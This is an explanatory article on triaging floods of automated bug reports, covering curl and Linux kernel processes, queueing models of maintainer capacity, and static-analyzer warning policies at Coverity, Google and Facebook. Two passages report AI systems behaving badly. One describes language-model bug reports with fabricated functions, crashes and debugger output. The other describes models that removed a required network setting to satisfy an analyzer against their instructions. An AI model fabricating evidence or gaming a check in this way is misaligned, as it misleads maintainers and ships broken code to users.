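# Bug triage under floods of automated reports, from fuzzers to language models

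## What bug triage is and where machine-made reports come from

Bug triage means deciding whether a report about a piece of software is true, new and serious, and what to do with it. The term comes from emergency medicine, where staff sort patients by how urgently they need care. In an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and reuse, triage falls to the maintainers, often volunteers, who have the authority and duty to accept changes to the code. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2025), in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review...*, surveyed and interviewed maintainers who handle security reports, and noted that these maintainers typically have neither a security background nor adequate funding.

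Much of the public evidence about triage comes from two projects, curl and the Linux kernel. curl is a command-line tool and programming library for transferring data over the internet. It has about 185,000 lines of C and runs on billions of devices. The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. It divides a computer's hardware among programs and keeps users isolated from one another.

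For a long time, most bug reports came from users who had run into a problem or specialists who had gone looking for one. Programs now produce a great many reports with very little effort from the people running them, but checking reports has not become similarly easy for maintainers. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, wrote that assessing a security report takes hours to days, although the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem (Stenberg, 2026).

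### One security report, from receipt to release

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) described how the curl project handles a stranger's claim of a vulnerability, for example that a malicious web server can make curl write past the end of a block of memory. The project has since changed a few of its rules.

The reporter submits the claim on HackerOne, a website for vulnerability reports, where only the reporter and a handful of trusted maintainers can read it. Someone on curl's security team replies to show that a human has seen it. In September 2025 the team had seven members and sent its first reply within an hour on average. Acknowledging reports takes little work when they arrive one at a time. But in November 2026, an automated email from the AI company Anthropic brought 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he filed them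 one by one over several days to make them easier for the rest of the team to handle.

Next, a maintainer has to reproduce the problem. A good report includes a reproducer, an input or script that triggers the fault on demand. The maintainer builds the program and runs the reproducer to see whether the fault occurs. If the reporter didn't send one, a maintainer has to write it, because the team also needs it to test the eventual fix, as Stenberg pointed out in a guide for reporters. The maintainers Ayala and colleagues studied ranked missing proof as their third greatest challenge.

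The Linux kernel's reporting rules, *Security bugs*, go further and require a reproducer on the grounds that "if an issue cannot be reproduced, it is not exploitable". Read literally, that is too strong, because some faults depend on timing or unusual hardware and can be hard to trigger even with an honest attempt. The rule makes more sense as a way of assigning the work of demonstrating a fault to the person who reports it.

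A report may describe a real bug that has already been reported or fixed, so maintainers compare it with earlier reports and recent code changes, looking for the same underlying cause. This is called deduplication. The reporter can do part of it by testing the newest version. The kernel's developers insist on this because a significant share of the reports they get are about bugs they have already fixed. But outsiders can't search a project's private reports, so the few people with access have to do the rest of the comparison.

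The team then assesses severity by asking whether an attacker could use the fault and, if so, how hard the attack would be and how much harm it could do. Under curl's disclosure policy, the team rates severity as low, medium, high or critical, weighing factors such as the privileges an attacker needs, the build options and protocols involved, and the platform. Many other organisations use CVSS, a standard formula that turns similar factors into a score from 0 to 10, but curl's team considers it broken and declines to use it. Several maintainers usually take part in the assessment, so a doubtful claim that takes a day to assess can occupy three or four people for that day.

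Most reports go no further. The team either dismisses them or moves them to the public bug tracker as ordinary bugs. When it rejects a claim, it should explain why to the reporter.

The maintainers work out a patch for each of the few reports that survive, often starting from one the reporter suggested. They rarely merge the suggested patch unchanged, because they know the architecture better than the reporter does, but it helps them understand the fault. Since October 2026, curl has fixed flaws of low or medium severity in the open, so that more people can share the work. The team fixes high and critical flaws on a private copy of the code and merges each fix no more than 48 hours before the release, so that attackers have little time to study the change.

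Somebody also has to write the security advisory, which explains the mistake, its possible consequences and which versions it affects. Ideally the reporter helps with the text. To identify the affected versions, a maintainer has to search through years of changes for the one that introduced the fault. curl normally ships a new version every eight weeks, or sooner if a flaw is serious enough. No more than a week before release, the team warns the people who package Linux distributions so that they can prepare their own updates. On release day, the team publishes the advisory and announces the flaw on its mailing lists. It also makes all reports public, including worthless ones, once it has dealt with them.

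A project with a single maintainer has the same steps, but one person, who may be a volunteer working in the evenings, has to do them all. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* recommends a vulnerability management team, which in such a project is just the maintainer, as well as a channel for reports, a way to develop patches in private and a list of parties to warn in confidence.

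### Bugs, vulnerabilities and the terms around them

A bug is any mistake in a program. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to harm users, and most bugs are not vulnerabilities. Whether a bug counts as one depends on what the software promises. If a malicious server can make curl crash, for example, the maintainers will fix the bug but will probably not call it a vulnerability, because such a server can already stall a transfer or flood the client with data, and because they expect applications to survive an ordinary crash.

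The Linux kernel's threat model, a published account of what the kernel does and does not protect against, separates vulnerabilities from regular bugs largely by privilege. A flaw that lets one ordinary user read another's protected files is a vulnerability, but a failure that occurs when an administrator mounts a corrupted disk image is a regular bug, because mounting a disk already requires privilege. A reporter who knows the code but has not read the threat model can therefore describe a memory error accurately but misjudge whether it is a vulnerability.

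A valid report describes a real problem, whether a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, and a false positive describes a problem that does not exist. A project's confirmed rate is the share of its security reports that it accepts as vulnerabilities. This rate can be low even when nearly every report is valid, because reports of ordinary bugs don't count as confirmed.

A confirmed vulnerability normally gets a CVE, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw and prompts users to check whether they need to update. Some organisations, called CNAs, may assign CVEs for their own software. curl is a CNA, and so is the Linux kernel's CVE team, which assigns CVEs freely. According to the kernel's *CVEs* document, this is because almost any bug at that level of a system might be exploitable, and nobody can be sure whether it is when the bug is fixed.

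This is consistent with the narrow threat model because the threat model and CVEs serve different people. Reporters can use the threat model to see which problems deserve urgent, private attention from maintainers. Users learn from a CVE that a fix might matter to them, and the kernel team leaves it to each user to work out whether it does. Projects also cannot always keep a real but minor vulnerability from getting a CVE. Stenberg noted that if curl refused to assign one, the reporter could appeal and someone else would assign it.

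Bug bounties pay outsiders for valid vulnerability reports. They began when finding a flaw took days of skilled work, and the payment was meant to persuade people to do it. It also attracts people who mostly want the money. Maintainers surveyed by Ayala and colleagues ranked hunters' focus on payment or CVEs among their hardest problems, along with the pressure to review, and curl no longer pays for reports.

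An embargo is a period in which those who know about a vulnerability keep it secret while maintainers prepare a fix or get it to users. Linux kernel developers will hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases. Secrecy means that only a few people can work on the problem or test the fix, and it protects users only until attackers find the same flaw. Machine discovery makes it less safe to assume that they haven't. The kernel's security team has seen several researchers find the same bug with AI, often on the same day, and it now requires reporters to treat bugs found with AI as public from the start but withhold the reproducer until a maintainer asks for it.

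### Four sources of machine-made reports

Static analyzers, in use since the 1970s, look for bugs by reading code without running it. Each warning gives a file, a line number, the name of the suspicious pattern and, in the better tools, the sequence of steps that would lead to the bug. For example, an analyzer may flag a function that copies a user's name into a 64-byte buffer without checking the length. The warning may be right, or every part of the program that calls the function may already check the length in code the tool did not follow. Because the analyzer has not run the program, there is no failure to examine, and the maintainer has to read the code to decide whether one is possible.

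A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and records the crashes, so its reports start from a failure that has already happened. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (December 2016) introduced a service that continuously fuzzes widely used open-source software on the company's machines. According to Google's *Architecture*, a maintainer or volunteer first writes a fuzz target, a small piece of code that feeds the generated bytes to part of the program. The service then builds the project and fuzzes it, with added checks that stop the program as soon as it touches memory it should not.

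When the program crashes, the service automatically compares the crash with earlier ones, reduces the input to the smallest version that still causes the crash, and files a report. According to Pigweed's *reproducing oss fuzz bugs*, a guide for developers of one such project, the report includes the failing input, the function calls that led to the crash, and the range of code revisions in which the fault appeared. An early report on FreeType, a library that displays fonts on over a billion devices, identified a two-byte read past the end of a buffer and gave the exact source line.

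A maintainer with a working fuzz target can reproduce such a crash with one command. Reproduction, often the most tedious step of triage, therefore takes very little effort. Google's *Fixing a bug* describes how the service reruns the input every day until the crash is gone. The input proves that the program fails, but a person still has to assess severity by judging whether an attacker could deliver those bytes in real use and gain anything by it.

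Reports from people using language models came next. Somebody has an AI system read a project's code and submits what it writes, with or without checking it. The report is prose, usually long, that explains the supposed flaw, estimates its impact, and perhaps includes a script and a patch. All of it can be invented. In one report that Stenberg analyzed, the supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash never happened, and the debugger session and register contents offered as proof were made up. Maintainers use the term "AI slop" for fluent machine-written reports whose claims are false or empty.

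The label does not fit every report made with AI. Stenberg wrote that by the autumn of 2026, AI was involved in every vulnerability report curl received, and that the reports were typically accurate and often came with good reproducers. Unlike older tools, the newer ones can examine code that will not build on the machine at hand and can use comments and knowledge of network protocols as clues.

Still, a script attached to a report doesn't prove the bug until someone runs it. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, found that maintainers reject 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers, compared with 5.14% of others, so a maintainer cannot take one on trust. AI-written reports can also take longer to read than static warnings, which are short. Kernel developers complain of AI-written reports that run to several pages and add theoretical consequences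 to the one fact they need.

The newest source is the company that runs its own models on many projects and reports the results. The results start as candidate findings, which are possible bugs that a tool has flagged and no person has checked. Anthropic sends some of its candidates to outside security firms, which reproduce each problem, judge its severity and write the report for the maintainer (Anthropic, 2026). It sends others straight to the project without that independent check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them, and these may include false positives. Well over half of the findings the company had reported by early November 2026 went straight to the project.

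Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher has generally reviewed each report, and the company attaches a candidate patch where its tools produce one. A maintainer who receives such a finding needs to know whether it is a nearly finished case or an unchecked suspicion. The bundle of 45 claims that curl received in November was among the better-prepared. Each claim had its own write-up and reproducer, and many had a patch, but the maintainers still had to decide whether each fault was a vulnerability.

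## Working out how many reports a team can handle

Whether a team can keep up with its reports depends on how many arrive, how many hours each one takes and how many hours the team has. This arithmetic shows how a project can fall behind because its reports have improved.

### Work per report

Every report takes time to check, and a valid one also takes time to repair. On average, then:

*work per report = checking time + (share valid × repair time)*

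Checking time and repair time are both in person-hours, so a half-hour discussion among three maintainers counts as an hour and a half. Checking covers all the work up to deciding whether the problem is real, and repair covers the work that follows if it is. For a vulnerability, repair includes the advisory as well as the patch. An ordinary bug needs little more than the patch, so a project that receives mostly ordinary bugs has a lower average repair time.

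The time needed to check a report varies widely. Stenberg estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025) that every report to curl occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. Only about 5% of reports in that period described genuine vulnerabilities.

A team's utilisation is the share of its available time that the reports take up:

*utilisation = reports per week × work per report ÷ hours available per week*

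Above 100%, work arrives faster than the team can do it, so the backlog grows. The team usually has fewer hours available than its size suggests. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a mathematical model of people checking AI output, counts only the attention of the few people qualified to do the review. Stenberg works on curl full time, but he noted that some of his teammates might have three hours a week for the project. A single difficult report can take up all of that time.

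### Waiting times below full load

A team can have enough hours on average and still keep reporters waiting for weeks, because reports arrive irregularly and the team cannot save spare hours from a quiet week for a busy one.

The simplest queueing model, known as M/M/1, shows how much this matters. It treats the team as one worker who takes reports in order of arrival and always works at the same speed. Reports arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. Most take a short time and a few take very long, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution. Nobody withdraws a report or throws one away unread. Under these assumptions:

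*average time to completion = work time ÷ (1 − utilisation)*

A report's work time is how long the team would need if it had nothing else to do, and its time to completion is the work time plus the wait. At 50% utilisation, the time to completion is on average 2 times the work time. At 90% it is 10 times, and at 95% it is 20 times. Going from 90% to 95% adds less than 6% to the team's work but doubles the average time to completion.

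To derive the formula, let S be the work time and T the average time to completion. If N reports are in the system on average when a new one arrives, the new one has to wait for them and then take its own turn, so T = (N + 1) × S. (The exponential assumption lets a half-finished report count as a whole one.) N also equals the arrival rate times T, because the longer each report stays, the more of them are present at once. Substituting this for N gives T = S + (arrival rate × S) × T. The product in brackets is the utilisation, and solving for T gives the formula.

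In *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) used this queue to model how GitHub reviews security advisories. They estimated 3.413 arrivals a day and set the capacity at 3.433, a load of about 99.4%. At that load, a review that would take seven hours on its own takes about 50 days, including the wait. They chose the capacity to match the observed average delay, so the match doesn't test the model. But the model does show that a nearly full queue is sensitive to small changes in capacity, since 1% more would cut the modelled delay to about 18 days.

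The model also overestimates the typical wait. Under it, half of the advisories would wait more than about 35 days, but GitHub reviewed half of those from projects' own pages within about two days of the patch. A small number of very late reviews seems to account for much of the average wait.

### How better reports can overload a team

A hypothetical team receives 10 reports a week and has 40 hours to handle them. Checking each report takes 1.5 hours, and fixing the bug takes another 8 hours if the report is valid. The table compares a period in which 5% of reports are valid with one in which 55% are.

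| | 5% valid | 55% valid |
|---|---|---|
| Work per report | 1.9 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Work per week | 19 hours | 59 hours |
| Utilisation | 48% | 148% |
| Work per valid finding | 38 hours | 10.7 hours |

With the better reports, the team gets more than three times as many valid findings per hour of work, which is the usual measure of efficiency. But it is now overloaded, and its backlog grows by 19 hours of work, or about three reports, every week. With these numbers, the team runs out of time once more than 31% of its reports are valid. False reports take less work in one respect, because the work ends when the team rejects them.

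The size of the effect depends on the repair time, and eight hours may be too high, since curl's fixes are usually quick. If repair took one hour, the load would rise from 15.5 hours to 20.5, which the team could easily handle. But Stenberg observed in his October 2026 slides that higher-quality reports take longer to assess because nobody can dismiss them quickly. With one-hour repairs and 55% valid reports, the team would still be at capacity if checking each report took about three and a half hours. Better reports can therefore raise the load by adding either checking time or repair work.

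The batch Anthropic sent to curl in November is a real case of accurate reports creating work. According to Stenberg, 41 of the 45 claims identified real problems, although only five were vulnerabilities. At the invented team's rates, the batch would have taken about 395 hours, or ten weeks. The curl maintainers gave every claim a first verdict within days, and only eleven of the problems were still waiting for a fix when he wrote about them, so eight hours per fix is evidently too much for many minor bugs. The batch still kept the maintainers busy, and Stenberg wondered whether findings this trivial justified staying in the programme.

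In the model in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026), an organisation's backlog stays stable as long as the discovery rate multiplied by the valid share is below its repair capacity. This limit counts only valid findings, so for the invented team, when 5% of reports are valid, it includes the 4 hours of repair but not the 15 hours of checking.

### The cost of producing and checking a report

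Valsorda (2026) argued in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that the bottleneck is now working out which possible issues are real. Valsorda, who formerly led the security team for the Go programming language, suspects that attackers face the same bottleneck.

An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which would cost $128,000 to review at 30 minutes each. Stenberg's slides quote these figures from *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, an article by the head of security at Contrast Security, which sells security software. The company has an interest in the comparison, as the article goes on to recommend monitoring applications while they run.

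At half an hour each, checking 3,560 findings takes 1,780 hours, which costs $128,160 at $72 an hour. Each finding costs about 9 cents to produce and $36 to check, roughly 400 times as much.

Contrast Security assumed the 30 minutes per finding rather than measuring it, so the $128,000 is an estimate, not actual spending. The article concedes that many of the findings are not worth triaging. If five minutes per finding were enough, the review would cost about $21,000, still 68 times the price of the scan.

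The ratio also depends heavily on the kind of scan. The $315 paid for a basic scan with a general-purpose model. Contrast Security ran three scans on a smaller application of 50,000 lines, one of them with Claude Security, Anthropic's scanner. The table uses the same $36 per finding for each scan.

| Scan | Computing cost | Findings | Cost of review | Review ÷ computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $3 | 36 | $1,296 | 432 |
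| Several specialised AI agents | $50 | 8 | $288 | 6 |
| Claude Security | $236 | 19 | $684 | 3 |

For the large application, the company projected that a scan with specialised agents would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in computing, and $65,000 to $150,000 including review. Computing would then cost more than review. The total would not be much lower than before, but whoever runs the scan would pay more of it.

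Inside one company, that makes little difference to the budget. In open source, the person who runs the scan usually isn't one of the people who check the results, so a reporter can save $50 on computing and leave volunteers with many more hours of work.

### Duplicates, faster checking and bursts

Suppose that four of the invented team's ten weekly reports are duplicates, and that 55% of the other six are valid. If the team can recognise a duplicate in ten minutes, the weekly load is about 36 hours and the team just keeps up. If it spends the full 1.5 hours on each duplicate before noticing the common cause, the load is over 41 hours and the backlog grows. Duplicates are more likely when many people run the same tools on the same code, so a team may need to spot them quickly to stay under its limit.

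Faster checking helps most when few reports are valid. When 5% of reports are valid, halving the checking time reduces the load from 19 hours to 11.5. At 55%, even instant checking would leave 44 hours of repair, and the team would still be overloaded. Usable patches would help more if they cut the average repair to four and a half hours or less.

A tool can also reduce the number of reports that people have to check. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (2025) tested this on reports about packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. An existing tool automatically confirmed 644 of 1,883 reports by constructing a working exploit. A language model then ranked 119 reports that the tool could not confirm, 67 of which were exploitable. An analyst following the ranking would find 90% of the exploitable ones after 74 inspections, 31% fewer than the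 107 expected in random order. An analyst who stopped there would miss about six exploitable flaws.

Filtering by AI alone was less successful in Contrast Security's tests. A panel of three models confirmed 14.9% of the findings and marked 57% as needing more analysis. Engineers reviewed the results and found that half of the remaining findings were false positives. Newer models have since overtaken those in the panel, but any filter has to save more time than its mistakes waste.

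Bartolucci and Vivo turned this requirement into a formula. AI assistance relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing the AI's work and correcting the errors the review misses take less time than doing the job by hand, and if enough of the work goes through the AI. Suppose assistance cut the invented team's work per report from 5.9 hours to 3, including corrections. The team would have to use it on about two-thirds of its reports to get back to 100%.

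Bursts lengthen the wait even if the average load stays the same. A standard approximation extends the simple queue to irregular arrivals:

*average wait before work starts = utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation) × (arrival variability + work variability) ÷ 2 × work time*

Each variability is the variance divided by the square of the mean, and both equal 1 in the simplest queue. At 80% utilisation, a report in that queue waits 4 times the work time before anyone starts on it. If reports come in clumps and the arrival variability is 5, the wait rises to 12 times the work time.

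curl had such a clump in July 2025, when eight reports arrived in a week instead of the usual two or so. By Stenberg's estimate of the time each report takes, that meant somewhere between 12 and 96 person-hours of checking. A pause in accepting reports can also produce a burst later. After curl stopped taking vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026, Stenberg (2026) warned that a backlog of held reports might arrive at once, with more duplicates than usual.

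Uneven work times also lengthen waits. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, tasks take an hour each by hand, with little variation. With AI they take 51 minutes on average, but a few return for long corrections. When manual work would fill half the team's capacity, using AI raises the average wait from 33 minutes to 42. AI shortens waits only once the manual workload passes about 76% of capacity.

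### Where the model fails

In the queueing model, people work at the same speed however many reports are waiting. In practice they may speed up, skip reports or quit. Bartolucci and Vivo show that checking less can be a rational response to congestion, because each minute spent on one item delays all the others. Checking less lowers the calculated utilisation, but the team misses more errors, some of which come back as further work.

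Evidence from patent offices supports the concern about speed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners who had less time for each application after they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Bug triage is different work, but it also depends on someone taking the time to look for reasons to reject a report.

A team's capacity falls when someone quits. Five volunteers who each give eight hours a week and face 36 hours of work are at 90% of capacity. If one leaves, the same work puts the other four at 112.5%. A model that assumes fixed hours leaves out the possibility that the workload drove the volunteer away.

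The assumption that every report eventually gets finished is also wrong for many projects. Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, examined 2,000 issues from Apache projects and 2,000 from the core of Mozilla's software, most of them presumably ordinary bugs. About 94% of the Apache issues and nearly all of the Mozilla ones entered queues with an estimated load of 100% or more. Issues in those queues took about three times as long to resolve as issues in shrinking queues. These projects still release software because they can leave less important issues open indefinitely.

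For such a team, the order of work matters more than the average delay. Stucke replayed the records with the same capacity but put the most severe issues first. Critical issues then spent 227 fewer days in the queue at Apache and 59 fewer at Mozilla. The total backlog did not shrink, so other issues waited longer.

The rate at which reports arrive also changes. In Faghani's model, some bugs are already in the program and new code adds others. If no new bugs were added, better tools would cause a surge of reports and then run out of bugs to find. In software that keeps changing, the surge can pass, but the long-run flow of valid reports depends on how fast developers introduce new bugs. Stenberg expected curl's load to rise further before the surge slowed. A team working at over 100% of its capacity during a surge may be able to catch up afterwards if its maintainers haven't left.

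## Deciding which warnings a static analyzer should show

Static analyzers were producing more warnings than developers could read long before language models wrote bug reports. Software companies spent years working out which warnings to show and to whom, and three published detailed accounts.

### Why analyzers raise false alarms

A static analyzer has to judge, without running a program, whether any run of it could go wrong. No tool can get this right for every program, and on millions of lines of code even a good approximation takes too long unless the tool simplifies. It can treat some impossible runs as possible, which causes false alarms, or skip code that is hard to analyze, which makes it miss bugs.

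*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a Java program that stores a fixed, harmless value in a table under the name A and text from a user under the name B. The program then fetches the value under A and uses it in a system command. This is safe, but the analyzers CodeQL and Semgrep both warn that a user could inject a command. They follow untrusted text into the table but don't track which value comes out.

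Xiong and Zhang also ran four analyzers on a benchmark of 2,740 small test programs, about half of them vulnerable.

| Analyzer | Vulnerable programs flagged | Safe programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 97.0% | 68.2% |
| SonarQube | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| Semgrep | 90.4% | 74.8% |
| Joern | 8.2% | 7.2% |

SonarQube flagged nearly everything, so its warnings were almost useless for telling these programs apart. Joern raised few false alarms but found very little, perhaps because it has few built-in rules for Java. CodeQL raised fewer false alarms than SonarQube and also missed fewer bugs, so a better analyzer can reduce both. With any one analyzer, though, showing fewer warnings usually means missing more bugs.

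The right balance depends on what each error costs. Taken on its own, a warning is worth checking if:

*chance that it is real × cost of missing the bug > cost of checking*

Suppose checking a warning takes 15 minutes. If missing a real bug would lead to 10 hours of work, the warning is worth checking when the chance that it is real is above 2.5%. If missing the bug would lead to only one hour of work, the chance has to be above 25%. Distefano and colleagues (2019) take this approach in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, accepting more false alarms about security and privacy than about crashes. But this calculation treats each warning separately, while in practice a false alarm makes developers less willing to read the next one.

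### Ranking and hiding warnings

Teams usually rank warnings by how serious the bug would be and how likely the warning is to be right. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010), an account of the commercial analyzer Coverity, reports that simple analysis often gives the best warnings, because each extra step of reasoning is another chance for the tool to make a mistake or for the developer to lose track of the argument.

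A team with a large backlog can also hide all its existing warnings and show only new ones. Many of Coverity's customers arrived at this independently. As a rough rule, they fixed everything if there were fewer than 1,000 bugs, and otherwise recorded the old ones and fixed only the new. Leaving old bugs alone is sensible because changing code that nobody has touched for years can break it. To keep old warnings hidden, the tool has to recognise them after the code around them has moved. Infer, one of Facebook's analyzers, does this by comparing the type of bug and the error message without the line numbers.

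Developers can also mark individual warnings as false so that they don't come back, but these marks go out of date when the code changes. Xiong and Zhang cite research in which 50.8% of the marks no longer hid any warning but could still hide a real vulnerability later.

### Coverity: when customers stop trusting the tool

Coverity, a static analyzer, went on sale in 2002 and had about 700 customers by December 2009. In the company's experience, when more than 30% of a tool's warnings are false, people can easily start to ignore it, and the real bugs get lost among the false ones. The company aimed for less than 20% in its established checks, and when it had to choose, it usually preferred fewer false warnings to finding more bugs. The first few warnings mattered most, because customers tended to write off the whole tool if about three in a row were false.

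Some of the warnings that customers rejected were correct. When Coverity flagged code that wrote one element past the end of an array, a programmer wrongly replied that the C standard allowed it. Bessey and colleagues found that customers commonly labelled a warning false if they didn't understand it. Each time they did this, they trusted the tool less and found it easier to dismiss the next warning.

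The company responded by dropping some checks that worked. Concurrency errors, for example, occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. For many years the company left out warnings about these errors because they were difficult to explain to customers, even though they were not too difficult to find.

Improvements to Coverity's analyzer also caused trouble. One customer had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 errors when an upgrade raised the total to 3,600. The manager was furious that the upgrade seemed to have undone the team's work and that the old version had missed so many errors. Coverity tried to keep the change in reported bugs below 5% per release.

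The 30% figure is a rule of thumb from people who sold and supported the product. They published no counts behind it and warned against generalizing from one product.

### Google: counting warnings that nobody acts on

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) describes three attempts to get Google's engineers to use FindBugs, an analyzer for Java. In the first, which began in 2006, the tool ran every night and listed its findings on a dashboard. Few engineers looked at the dashboard, because it was outside their usual workflow and mixed old warnings with new ones.

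A small team then began sorting the new warnings by hand and filing bug reports. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog and reviewed 3,954 of 9,473 warnings. The reviews led to 1,746 bug reports, but engineers fixed only 640 of the problems, or 16% of the warnings reviewed. Many of the bugs were real but too minor to be worth fixing.

Google's third attempt showed the warnings in code review, where colleagues check a change before it joins the shared code. Google dropped this in 2011, when it replaced its review tool. Developers had lost confidence in the warnings, and they saw different ones because each could choose their own filters.

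Google's later tools used a different measure of error, the *effective false positive*, which is a warning that a developer sees and takes no positive action on. This includes a correct warning that the developer didn't understand, but not a mistaken one that led someone to improve the code anyway. For example, one check flagged incorrect calls to a text-formatting function that accepts only the placeholder %s. About once a week, a developer who had used another placeholder complained that the warning was wrong. The warning was right every time, and the complaints stopped once the team added the %s rule to the warning text.

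Google allows no effective false positives in compiler checks, because a compiler error stops the developer's work. Before turning on such a check, the responsible team fixes every existing case in the company's code. For warnings shown in code review, Google allows up to 10% effective false positives. According to a footnote, one of the authors picked this number "somewhat arbitrarily", although it seemed to suit developers and matched limits at other companies.

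To enforce the limit, Google counts clicks on two buttons, "Please fix" and "Not useful", and switches off an analyzer that gets too many complaints. In January 2018, people clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times, or roughly one complaint for every 20 requests to fix something. These figures omit warnings that developers ignored without clicking either button. The definition counts those warnings as effective false positives, so the true rate could be well above 5%.

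### Facebook: the same analyzer with a list and in code review

At first, Infer ran once a night on all the code of Facebook's Android app. Infer's developers reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the programmers they thought best able to fix them. Almost nobody acted on them, although Infer's developers believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false.

The team then had Infer comment on proposed changes during code review, and programmers fixed over 70% of the issues. Facebook had elsewhere reported a fix rate of around 80%. The effective false positive rate, as Google defines it, fell from nearly 100% to less than 30% with no change in the analysis.

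Distefano and colleagues report two explanations from the company's programmers. To fix a bug from the list, they had to stop what they were doing and turn their attention to a different problem, and the bug was often in code they had never worked on. In code review, they were already thinking about the change and had usually written the faulty line themselves.

Timing may not account for the whole difference. The list covered bugs already in the app, while the comments covered only bugs that a change would introduce, and new bugs may matter more. When Google surveyed its developers, they considered 74% of the issues caught by the compiler to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in code already in use. Testing and review had probably caught the worst bugs by then. Facebook's list was also very short, and the company did not randomly assign warnings to the two methods.

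Lists of warnings worked better for people whose job was to read them. Zoncolan, Facebook's analyzer for security and privacy flaws, gives security engineers a full list of its findings. Once a type of warning has proved reliable, the team also shows it in code review. About a third of the types had reached that stage by 2019. Over six months, Zoncolan's warnings led to the discovery of 122 severe flaws in existing code and stopped 211 more in code review.

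### Volunteer projects and harmful fixes

The percentages in the three accounts measure different things. Coverity's 30% is the share of warnings that are false, Google's 10% is a limit on the share of warnings that nobody acts on, and Facebook's 70% is the share of bugs fixed. Coverity's account also covers seven years with many customers, while Google's 16% comes from one week.

All three accounts describe companies with paid programmers, and Google and Facebook also had staff who tuned the analyzers. Some of their methods should still work in a volunteer project. A maintainer can run an analyzer on each proposed change and ask the contributor to deal with the warnings before accepting it. The contributor wants the change accepted and still remembers the code. But an outsider who scans a whole project and sends in the results gives the maintainers a list of old problems. Even paid programmers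 at Google and Facebook rarely responded to such lists.

Open-source maintainers sometimes act on such a list. Facebook's team reported 15 bugs that Infer had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the project fixed all of them. One of the warnings involved a chain of 61 steps. Fifteen reports are few enough to read with care, so this success is weak evidence of how a project would cope with hundreds.

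Acting on a misleading warning can be worse than ignoring it. In 2006, a developer of Debian, a Linux distribution, removed two lines from its copy of OpenSSL because a tool called Valgrind had warned that they used uninitialised memory. (Valgrind examines programs as they run, so it isn't a static analyzer.) One of the lines fed random data into the generator for encryption keys. Until someone discovered the mistake in 2008, Debian produced only about 33,000 different keys of each type and size, few enough for an attacker to try them all.

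Language models can make the same kind of mistake when they revise code to satisfy an analyzer. In tests in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), an analyzer flagged a network setting that the task required. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite instructions to put the task first. A server without the setting can pass its tests and then fail when deployed. The study recommends filtering out such warnings before they reach a model.

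### Using language models to filter warnings

A model can also filter warnings by reading each one with the surrounding code and deciding whether to discard it. Keeping a false alarm wastes someone's time, but if the model discards a warning about a real bug, probably nobody will notice.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on 433 warnings from the Chinese technology company Tencent, of which 105 were real. Xiong and Zhang used 50 warnings from Java projects and 50 from C and C++ projects, and gave the models agent software to explore the code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 200 warnings about Android device drivers, of which 40 were real. The table shows some of the results, partly calculated from the published figures.

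| Warnings | Filter | False alarms removed | Real bugs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Claude Opus 4 with static analysis | 94% | 12% |
| Tencent | GPT-4o with static analysis | 98% | 25% |
| Java projects | GPT-5 agent | 93% | 67% |
| Java projects | DeepSeek agent | 39% | 0% |
| C and C++ projects | Claude Sonnet 4 agent | 95% | 4% |
| Android drivers | GPT-5.5 decides | 73–82% | 28–45% |
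| Android drivers | GPT-5.5 prepares, an analyzer decides | 64% | 0% |

The better filters at Tencent first work out the conditions a run must meet to fail, and a language model then judges whether the program can meet them. Without being given these conditions, the same models removed only 26% to 52% of the false alarms and discarded 16% to 38% of the real bugs.

Even a filter that discards some real bugs can help a team that is short of time. Tencent's staff spend 10 to 20 minutes on each warning, so reading all 433 would take 72 to 144 hours. With Claude Opus 4, the filter leaves about 112 warnings, which would take 19 to 37 hours. About 92 of those are real bugs, compared with about 27 in a random selection of 112 warnings. But a team with time to read all the warnings would miss about 13 real bugs by using the filter.

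The Java sample had only 19 real bugs, and one person labelled nearly all of it, so those percentages are rough. Most of the models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

High scores in this field can also be misleading. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier filter that scored 98.9% on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of real bugs found. About 85% of the warnings in that test were real, so a filter that kept every warning would have scored about 92%. In a further test on real projects, none of the warnings that experts could classify was a real bug, so that test could not show whether the filter would discard real bugs.

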